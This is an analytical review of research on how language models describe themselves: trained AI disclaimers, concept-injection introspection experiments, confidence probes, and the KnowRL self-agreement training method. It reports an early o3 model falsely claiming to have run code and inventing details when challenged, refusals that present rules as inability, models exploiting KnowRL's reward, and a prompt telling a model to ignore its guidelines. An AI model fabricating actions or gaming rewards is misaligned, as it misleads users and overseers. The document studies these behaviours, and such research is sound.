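When a model says "As an AI language model, I don't have access to that," the statement may be true, or it may be a phrase the model produces whenever a question looks like a certain type. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced such phrases through the training of OLMo 2, a model family whose developers publish their data and intermediate versions. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens. The Pile is a pretraining collection from before chat assistants were common, and Dolma stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining text.

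| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Fine-tuning examples | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

OLMo 2 did not learn the disclaimers in pretraining, although Šekrst had expected it to because its pretraining text includes chatbot transcripts. Given the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the 1-billion-parameter base model assigned 96 percent probability to "access" and 0.1 percent to "feelings". After fine-tuning on examples, each had about 25 percent. The base model could already write as a chatbot talking about itself, but 74 percent of the passages in which it did so continued a story about a chatbot, and fine-tuning made it write as that character by default.

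Preference training then made the denials more common. Asked directly about consciousness and other inner states, the model claimed to have them in 25 percent of its replies after fine-tuning on examples and 12 percent after DPO. But when Šekrst told the released model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25 replies, compared with 3 of 25 after fine-tuning alone. Removing the markers that show whose turn it is to speak also brought many of the claims back. The denials seem to depend on the assistant format rather than reflect a settled view. The model was very small, and Šekrst did not retrain it without the phrases, but the counts and the timing make a good case.

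Other developers' post-training has different effects. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 67 models before and after post-training. The tendency to claim warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning rose in 62 of them, by 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The tendency to claim distress or loss of control rose by only 0.04 on average, because increases of up to 0.41 in some models were largely offset by decreases of up to 0.39 in others.

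In finished models, habitual denials can also depend on the type of question. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) asked 115 models to choose a writing prompt for their own enjoyment and later surveyed them about the experience of writing. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5 percent of conversations, but denied having experiences in the survey in 85 percent. DeTure calls this trained misrepresentation, which goes beyond the evidence. Testing finished models doesn't show which stage of training produced the denials, and nobody knows whether they are false.

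To find out whether a model's habit of denial hides something true, researchers need an internal state they can check. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) created one by adding a pattern of numbers representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. The researchers then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B answered yes in 10.8 percent of these trials and never when nothing had been added. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, correct detections rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose to 7.3 percent. The model had information about the injection that its habit of refusing mostly kept out of its answers.

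The same work found that preference training can also help. The base model reported an injected thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In a set of OLMo 3.1 checkpoints, the model still could not tell the two cases apart after fine-tuning on examples, but it could after preference training with DPO. In the study's own training runs, DPO again worked, fine-tuning on only the preferred replies did not, and shuffling the preferences removed nearly all the benefit. DPO seems to help by teaching the model to say no when there is nothing to report, while the finished model's refusal habits make it say no too often.

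A model can learn to give disclaimers even if none appear in its training data. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) links models' reluctance to claim a mind to the same kind of refusal direction. The researchers located that direction with 260 harmful requests. Of these, 89 percent concerned malicious uses such as weapons and cyberattacks, and very few concerned AI feelings. They conclude that the reluctance is a side effect of safety training. However, the model wasn't trained on those 260 requests, so its developers may also have taught it to give disclaimers.

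*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model presents a rule against doing something as an inability to do it, which the paper calls "learned incapacity". The evidence is an interpretation of conversations, but the idea is easy to test. If a model says it can't summarise a political speech and then summarises a sports speech of the same length and difficulty, it probably could have summarised the political one too.

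### Habits that a model can describe

Models can also correctly report some behaviours they learned in training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then name it. For instance, a model trained to choose risky gambles called itself risk-seeking. This is hard to reconcile with the view that self-descriptions only repeat text about AI, because no such text could have contained information about the model's new habit.

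*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three original experiments on open models. After the gamble training, every answer to questions such as "risk or safety?" matched the trained habit. A model trained to write insecure code described its code correctly in about 85 percent of answers. In the third experiment, the model played a game in which it tried to get a user to say a secret word, and its answers fitted the word 56 to 66 percent of the time.

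These results came from a very small change to the model. In one layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, the researchers left $W$ alone and trained only a column of numbers $B$ and a row $A$, so that the output became

$$h=Wx+\alpha B(Ax)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $Ax$ is a single number, so training could only add more or less of the fixed pattern $B$. Adding one constant pattern directly worked about as well.

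This suggests that a pattern pushing the model towards risk could make it both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the model inspecting its own behaviour. Each pattern was also specific to one habit. The patterns for gambles and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and applying either one to questions about the other habit gave matching answers only 10 to 22 percent of the time.

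*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features of the options, and the model could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. A general push towards one word wouldn't produce a set of numbers like that. Still, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the untrained form of this ability unreliable. A model's success rate on coding problems is also very different from a strong, newly trained habit, because it varies with the problem and no single set of examples demonstrates it.

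### From symptom to likely cause

In the table, "controlled" means that researchers changed the suspected cause, or the activations it is thought to produce, and measured the result.

| Symptom | Likely cause in training | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Gives another company's name or an old version | Text about other assistants, or training on their replies | Conjecture from surveys |
| Rates its general ability too low | Pretraining text about older models | Conjecture |
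| Predicts its actions to match common stories about AI | Text about AI in pretraining | Controlled for choices between actions; conjecture for abilities |
| Claims to know unfamiliar facts | Fine-tuning on answers it did not know | Controlled for false answers; conjecture for claims to know |
| States high confidence whether right or wrong | Reward models that favour high confidence | Controlled |
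| Repeats "As an AI language model, I don't have…" | Stock phrases in fine-tuning and preference data | Phrase counts and comparison of training stages; no retraining without the phrases |
| Denies an internal state that is present | Refusal habits from post-training | Controlled for injected concepts; conjecture for other states |
| Says "I can't" when a rule forbids the task | Refusals that present rules as inability | Conjecture |
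| Correctly describes a habit nobody described to it | Fine-tuning on examples of that habit | Controlled; whether the model inspects itself is disputed |

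## Finding the causes in the architecture and the surrounding system

Training shapes a model's statements about itself, but the network's design and the software around it limit how accurate those statements can be. A wrong self-report may have any of three causes, each with its own test. There may be a read-out gap, where the model's activations carry information about likely success that its words do not convey. The model may lack that information. Or the network may use some components to do a task and others to describe it, so that the description has little to do with how the task was done.

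| Possible cause | Test | Expected result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out gap | Predict success from the activations and compare with stated confidence | The activations predict success better than the words do |
| Missing information | Put the information in the context window | The self-report becomes more accurate |
| Separate components for doing and describing | Trace the components that do the task | The description does not match the method |

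### Reading success from the activations

To look for a read-out gap, researchers use probes. A linear probe takes the activations $h$ at one token in one layer and computes

$$\hat y = w\cdot h+b$$

The researchers record $h$ for many questions, measure how often the model answers each one correctly, and choose $w$ and $b$ to keep the prediction errors small. The model's own weights stay the same. The numbers in $w$ define a direction. Moving the activations along it raises the prediction, and moving them at right angles to it changes nothing. The cosine similarity of two directions,

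$$\cos(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$$

is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times. They trained one probe to predict the success rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, this probe explained up to 55 percent of the variation in success rates on new questions. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating, and explained up to 85 percent of the variation. The two probes' directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

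A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 activations per token in each layer, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584}\approx 0.02$, so we should expect near-orthogonality by default. Orthogonal probes can also give similar predictions. Suppose two activations correlate at 0.9, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second. The probes' directions have a cosine of 0, but their predictions correlate at 0.9.

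To address this problem, Miao and Ungar also tried to predict stated confidence using only ten directions that predicted accuracy. Those directions explained at most about 6 percent of the variation in stated confidence, so the two signals do seem mostly separate. But this detailed geometry comes from a base model, which nobody had trained to rate its own confidence. The separation would be more surprising in a finished assistant.

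The relation between the confidence and accuracy signals also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as a difference in average activations, such as those on high-confidence questions minus those on low-confidence ones. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem registers as confidence.

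That explanation doesn't fit the set-up very well. The combined prompt asks for the rating first, and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The only difference was that the model had been told to solve the problem afterwards. The two extreme values also come from different layers, 21 and 15, so the change within any one layer is probably smaller than the gap between them. Still, it seems safer to ask for the rating in a separate run, as Miao and Ungar do when they use the accuracy probe to correct the stated number.

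They also added the confidence direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, which raised the average stated confidence on maths problems from 45 to 86 percent. Subtracting it lowered the average to 18 percent. The direction clearly controls stated confidence, but the method for building it compares the same question under different notes, one of which tells the model to keep its confidence below 20 on most problems. The direction may therefore capture obedience to such notes more than any estimate the model has of its chances.

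### What stated confidence follows

When a model rates an answer it has already given, it seems to retrieve a judgement it formed earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate confidence. The network processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so what it computes at the line break cannot depend on the request.

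The researchers took the activations at the line break from a question where the model had reported low confidence and put them into one where it had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps at the next token did neither. With a shorter prompt, they also stopped the token that produces the rating from drawing on earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than in a control, while blocking the line break changed about 21 percent. Most ratings still didn't change, so other routes must exist, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this cached confidence only as the dominant one.

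The stored judgement contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Kumaran and colleagues describe the judgement as a richer evaluation of the answer, but stated confidence was slightly worse than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

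This mechanism cannot help much with a feasibility judgement. A model predicting whether it can do a task has no answer to evaluate yet, so it has to rely on the task description.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what the stated number measures. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". For each set of ratings, Kumaran calculated

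$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The average over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format was +0.16. The ratings were considerably better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right.

A gap like this could arise simply because a model stands by every answer it rates above a fixed threshold, such as 70 percent. Its ratings would then predict the decision perfectly, even if they predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore tested four models on multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option as a measure of the evidence for that answer. He then removed the part of stated confidence that this probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model stood by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but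 not whether the answer was correct (0.49). Stated confidence thus seems to partly reflect a tendency to stand by an answer that is separate from the evidence for it, provided the option probabilities capture most of that evidence.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B show the same separation. A probe on activations from immediately after the answer, before any mention of a choice, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward signals that govern caution and refusal without tying them to correctness, but he did not test this.

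The 0.66 is also evidence against the idea that models have a much better estimate than the one they give. The model's ratings and option probabilities together predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. In this case, the output probabilities contained most of the information missing from the stated confidence, and the probe found little more.

A loose link between a model's words and its internal signals would help explain why stated confidence is unstable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five Qwen2.5 models express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. If all three formats drew on one internal estimate, they should have ranked the questions in roughly the same order. The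 rank correlations were +0.13 between numbers and labels, +0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

These models, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, did not show the link between ratings and decisions that Kumaran found. Almost nine in ten of their numerical ratings were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to compare with their decisions. Even on questions they rated that highly, the models passed 27 percent of the time.

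### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with success, including the topic of the question. To check for this, Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. Both predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually became useful within the first few layers, but in 9 of 11 tests they did no better at that point than the word-based classifier. The probe at the best layer beat the classifier in all 11 tests, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, although choosing the best of 21 layers inflates the probe's score.

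Miao and Ungar report no such comparison, so some of their probe's accuracy may come from recognising hard questions. A convincing test would show that a probe predicts the model's success better than the model's stated confidence, the wording of the question, or a probe trained on another model's activations.

The activations can also carry a clear signal that is relevant to success but doesn't predict it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result in the conversation with a wrong one. A probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer. Goel and colleagues had trained the probe to detect errors, though, and one trained on wrong final answers might have done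 better.

### Information the model never had

Some facts about a model's abilities are not in its activations at all. Suppose a user asks how often a model gives in when someone disputes a correct answer. The true rate is an average over many conversations:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[b(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a situation drawn from a set $D$, $y$ is the model's response, and $b$ is 1 if the model gives in and 0 otherwise. A forward pass processes only one text, so it does not run through the other situations in $D$ and count the outcomes.

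The same problem arises with a single task. Suppose a model has two approaches to it. The model chooses the first 60 percent of the time and succeeds with it 90 percent of the time. It chooses the second 40 percent of the time and succeeds with it 20 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=0.62$. To forecast 62 percent, the model would have to weigh both approaches before starting, but each attempt follows only one.

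A model can still make a good estimate. The value head that Kadavath and colleagues trained, like Miao and Ungar's probe, predicted success rates from a single pass because features of a question correlate with success. The weights can also hold lasting habits, and models can sometimes name a habit that fine-tuning gave them. But even if a model has failed at a thousand similar tasks in other conversations, it has no record of those attempts unless developers train it on the results or the software includes them in its input.

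Such a record can help. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, several models became more careful once they could see their failures. But the models Blandfort and Pawar tested used other models' records just as well as their own, so a record seems to work as ordinary evidence that is no more useful to the model it describes than to any other.

Software can also remove information that a model once had. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When users challenged such claims, the model often invented more details to defend them.

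The system discards o3's private reasoning before the next turn, and Transluce suggests that this contributes to the inventions. If a user asks how the model got a number, the reasoning that produced it is gone, so the model has to say so or make up a plausible story. Transluce also found more false claims about running code in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models. That fits the hypothesis, but the two groups were also trained differently, and Transluce lists rewards for correct final answers as another possible cause.

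Discarded reasoning could explain the invented details better than it explains the original claim, because when the model first says it has run code, its reasoning for that turn is still in the context window. Researchers could test this by repeating the conversations with the earlier reasoning left in place and counting how many of the later inventions disappear.

Models can use their earlier processing while the corresponding tokens remain in the context. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researcher inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he repeated the conversation but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations just before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model must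 have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word. When software deletes reasoning from the context, it also deletes the corresponding activations.

### Doing a task and describing it

A model may describe its work wrongly even when all the relevant information is in its context. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to represent something recognisable, and followed how the features influenced one another.

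To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That explanation is common in the text models learn from, and nothing in ordinary training compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer.

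The same study found a mechanism that affects whether a model claims to know something. In an assistant's replies, a group of features for "can't answer" is active by default. When the model recognises a name, features for known people and things suppress them. When asked about an invented person, the model said it didn't know, but it made up an answer after the researchers switched on the features for known names.

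The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. Recognising the name had apparently turned off the "can't answer" response before the model had found a fact to give. Whether the model admits ignorance therefore depends partly on how familiar the subject looks, rather than on a failed search for the answer.

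The models' reversals in *Mirage of Mastery* might be partly due to the substituted terms being less familiar to them, but that is only a guess. The tracing method works on only one prompt at a time and uses a simplified stand-in for parts of the network. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether models can sense their own states

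All three causes would matter less if models could reliably observe their own internal processes. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from concept injection, the method used in the "injected thought" experiments in the previous section.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must also depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That dependence must run through the model's internals, not through the model reading its own output and drawing conclusions from it. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, though the paper has only indirect evidence for this condition. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate but fails the second condition if the model merely learned the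 phrase.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injected concept and named it about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, neither model claimed to detect one. A reply counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The models detected abstract concepts such as justice most often. They needed some prompting, because when Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

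*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Some features, which the researchers call gates, push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a particular kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the suppressed gate activity into a prompt without an injection made the model report one up to 25 percent of the time. The gates resemble the default "can't answer" response, since both produce a negative answer unless other features suppress them.

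A simpler explanation, that an injection just pushes the model towards "Yes", does not seem to explain all the results. A model with this bias would appear to detect injections even if it could not. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts Godet's finding that in Mistral 22B, injections had a similar effect on the detection question and on absurd ones, such as whether 1+1=3. But in Opus 4.1, the same injections did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions, and Godet later found detection above chance on a task that did not involve yes or no. In Gemma, opposite injections could both trigger detection, which a push along a single "Yes" direction would not explain.

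Lederman and Mahowald proposed another explanation, that the injection makes the model assign a low probability to the preceding text, and the model then reports that something is off. They found that this could account for only some of the behaviour. They also found that models that correctly detected an injection often named the wrong concept. This agrees with the tracing in Gemma, where naming the concept relied mostly on later layers than detecting the injection did.

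These experiments seem to conflict with the comparisons between models described earlier, in which models usually predicted their own success or behaviour no better than others did. The two kinds of test differ in what there is to know. Normally a model's activations follow entirely from its weights and the text:

$$h=f_\theta(x)$$

Another model with similar weights can read the same text and get similar information, so the first model has little advantage. An injection changes the model's activations from $h$ to $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the added pattern and $\alpha$ its strength, but the text contains no sign of $v$. A model that detects the injection has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs lacks.

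The injection experiments are good evidence that some models have limited privileged access to artificial disturbances in their activations. They are much weaker evidence that a model can predict by introspection whether it will solve a coding problem, because nobody has added anything to its activations and it would have to detect how its own weights differ from those of similar models.

### What training could change

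Some of these limits come from the transformer design. At each layer, a token can use only what earlier tokens have computed by that layer. In Gemma 3 27B, the confidence signal formed at the line break around layers 21 to 25, early enough for the token producing the rating to use it around layers 30 to 36. If such a signal formed only in the last few layers, later tokens could make little use of it unless the model included it in its output. The design also carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Training can teach a model to estimate its success rate, but the fixed weights contain no record of what happens after training ends.

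Developers of the surrounding software decide whether a model's context includes its earlier reasoning, a correct list of its tools, and the results of past attempts. If the context omits these, training can at best teach the model to report that the information is missing.

Training is more likely to help where the model already has the information. Nothing in the architecture forces stated confidence to follow commitment, and the two probe directions that Miao and Ungar found come from learned weights. The gates in Gemma 3 27B also seem to develop their response to injections mainly in post-training, since that response is much weaker in the base model. Adding a single trained pattern to the finished model raised its detection rate by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the pattern, with no false alarms, so the model could detect much more than its normal answers showed.

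Teaching a model to describe its methods accurately would be harder. When the model explains its answer, it could in principle use the features that added 36 and 59, but developers would need to know the true method to reward a correct description, and tracing it takes a lot of work for each prompt. Success rates are much easier to measure, so training is more likely to improve a model's forecasts of whether it can do a task than its explanations of how it did it.

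## Training a model to agree with itself

The most direct way to make a model's account of its abilities consistent is to reward it for giving the same answer each time. Developers ask it the same question repeatedly, or in several wordings, and adjust the weights so that its answers agree more often. This saves work because nobody has to run the tasks or write an answer key. But the reward depends only on agreement, so the model is rewarded as much for a false answer as for a true one, provided it repeats them equally often.

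### How KnowRL works

KnowRL, which Kale and Dhami published in October 2025, rewards agreement among feasibility judgements. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for 30 iterations. Each iteration runs through these steps twice, once for feasible tasks and once for infeasible ones:

1. The model reads three example tasks and proposes new ones that it thinks it can do, or can't do. Ten to fifteen repeats produce about 50 to 60 tasks.
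2. The model judges each task eight times and answers "Feasible" or "Infeasible" each time.
3. Each task earns a reward equal to the share of its judgements that are in the majority.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the tasks and their rewards to update the weights.

At first, the examples come from a set of 100 tasks that the model wrote and people checked. Later iterations add tasks on which the model's judgements agreed strongly, so training needs no labels once it has started.

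For a task $x$ with judgements $y_1,\dots,y_k$, the reward is

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[y_i=\text{Maj}\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}\big]$$

With $k=8$, a model earns 0.75 on a task it calls feasible six times and infeasible twice, and the minimum, 0.5, on a task where its answers split evenly. A model that answers at random averages 0.64, because random answers also produce majorities. A model that always answers "infeasible" earns the maximum, 1, even if it knows nothing about the tasks.

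KnowRL attaches each reward to the proposed task rather than to the eight judgements. If the update acts only on the proposals, the model learns to write tasks that are easy to classify and may get no better at classifying hard ones. *SeRL* (2025), the self-play method that KnowRL adapts, instead rewards each answer for matching the majority answer.

The listed settings also give a temperature of 0 for the judgements, which may be a misprint. At that temperature, all eight judgements would be nearly identical, so almost every task would earn the full reward and the model would have very little to learn from.

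In spot checks during training, Kale and Dhami saw the model exploit the reward. Certain keywords and phrasings raised agreement, and the model began to write overly simple or overly complex tasks. They added three filters to discard such tasks:

- The redundancy filter removes tasks whose wording overlaps too much with existing ones.
- The keyword filter removes tasks with terms such as "image", "video" or "training models", which a text-only model easily recognises as infeasible.
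- The perplexity filter removes tasks that the base model finds very improbable as text, which tend to be garbled.

None of the filters checks whether a judgement is true, and some very easy tasks got through. At iteration 25, one of Llama's feasible tasks was to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French. One of Qwen's infeasible tasks asked for the best way to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which is a matter of policy more than ability.

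### What KnowRL improved

Kale and Dhami tested the models' self-agreement with the test from *Line of Duty*, in which a model writes tasks and later judges them. They used 250 feasible and 250 infeasible tasks. They also tested the models on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset.

| Model | Test | Before | After 30 iterations | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
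| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-agreement | 33.56% | 42.99% | 9.43 | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Self-agreement | 39.22% | 48.29% | 9.07 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SelfAware F1 | 56.12% | 63.10% | 6.98 | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SelfAware F1 | 62.17% | 68.29% | 6.12 | 10% |

The abstract reports relative gains of "28% in accuracy and 12% in F1", which look larger than the absolute changes in points. With 500 tasks per test, the gains in self-agreement are about three times their standard error, so they are probably not just sampling noise.

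It is less clear that they reflect better self-knowledge. The model writes its own test, so it will score higher if it has learned to write more clear-cut tasks. Calling more tasks "feasible" could also raise the score. If Kale and Dhami scored answers as in *Line of Duty*, a model that called every task feasible would get 50 percent, more than either trained model.

The SelfAware results are better evidence because the model doesn't write the questions, but they have a similar problem. A model that called all 1,000 questions unanswerable would find every unanswerable one and be right half the time. If F1 is computed for the unanswerable questions, as in the original SelfAware study, that model would score

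$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}=66.7\%$$

This is higher than Llama's final score and less than two points below Qwen's. Kale and Dhami report only F1, so the gains could come partly from models calling more questions unanswerable.

The only comparison was with the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of KnowRL's improvement came from rewarding agreement. Running the same training with random rewards would be a useful control. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved reasoning as much as correct ones did.

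### How a model becomes consistently wrong

Rewarding agreement among judgements strengthens whichever judgement the model already favours. Suppose a model gives its favoured judgement 70 percent of the time on every task, and that judgement is right on a share $m$ of the tasks. Its accuracy is

$$0.7m+0.3(1-m)=0.3+0.4m$$

If training makes the model give its favoured judgement every time, its accuracy becomes $m$. Accuracy rises from 62 to 80 percent when $m=0.8$, but falls from 46 to 40 percent when $m=0.4$. The trained model is perfectly consistent and gets the full reward in both cases, so the reward can't show whether training helped. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows more generally that rewarding a model for matching its most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

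Experiments in mathematics show both outcomes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math 7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems was about as high as when it was rewarded for correct answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. That is an optimal strategy under this reward, just as answering "infeasible" to every task is in KnowRL.

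Rahman and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Qwen2.5 3B after 500 steps of training on science questions. KnowRL's 30 iterations come to only about 200 updates at its listed batch size, so its training may have stopped too early for a collapse to appear.

Majority voting works surprisingly well even when many of the majority answers are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to how training combines problems. Each update adds up the changes from a whole batch, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while those of the correct labels add up. In one batch, the update made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

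Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong majority answer. As the batch grows, the size of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update that correct labels would give, approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct changes, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each group points in a common direction. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and the misdirection vanishes, however many labels are wrong. Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping 30 percent of the correct labels. Random flips left the direction of the update intact, but flips chosen by a rule based on response length destroyed it.

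Errors in feasibility judgements are probably the harmful kind. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its success on coding problems. If most wrong judgements are "feasible", they are likely to push the weights in the same direction. Mistakes on a maths problem can also scatter across many wrong answers, leaving the correct answer as the most common one, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have measured the direction of errors in feasibility judgements.

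Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to detect when accuracy peaks. The equivalent for KnowRL would be to have the model attempt a sample of the tasks at each checkpoint and compare the results with its judgements. That would limit the damage, but it would require running some of the tasks, which KnowRL otherwise avoids.

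### Turning repeated answers into a stated confidence

An answer that a model gives nine times out of ten is often more likely to be right than one it gives less consistently. Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried distillation, which here means training the model to state in a single reply what repeated sampling would show.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B. He pre-registered the experiment, filing the method and success criteria in advance. Before training, the model answered trivia questions with near-maximum confidence 97.7 percent of the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.554.

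Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set each question's confidence target by how many were correct, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. Although he calls this self-consistency, it requires an answer key. Ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5 percent, whereas a score based only on agreement would give them the maximum.

The original plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Most of these had a target of 95 percent, so the model could do well in training by stating high confidence every time. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent. The result was a failure under the pre-registered rules.

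Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, including those it usually got wrong, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so practice in stating high and low numbers doesn't explain the improvement. The trained model's AUROC came close to the 0.805 that a probe achieved on the original model's activations in the main test, so training seems to have closed much of the read-out gap on these questions.

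After training, nearly all the model's replies gave a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent. Answers given at 5 percent were correct 22.3 percent of the time, and those given at 95 percent were correct 77.1 percent of the time. The difference helps users decide which answers to check, but both confidence levels are about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Accuracy on trivia also fell to 49.7 percent, so training changed the answers as well as the confidence. On MMLU, which was not part of training, AUROC improved only from 0.535 to 0.616.

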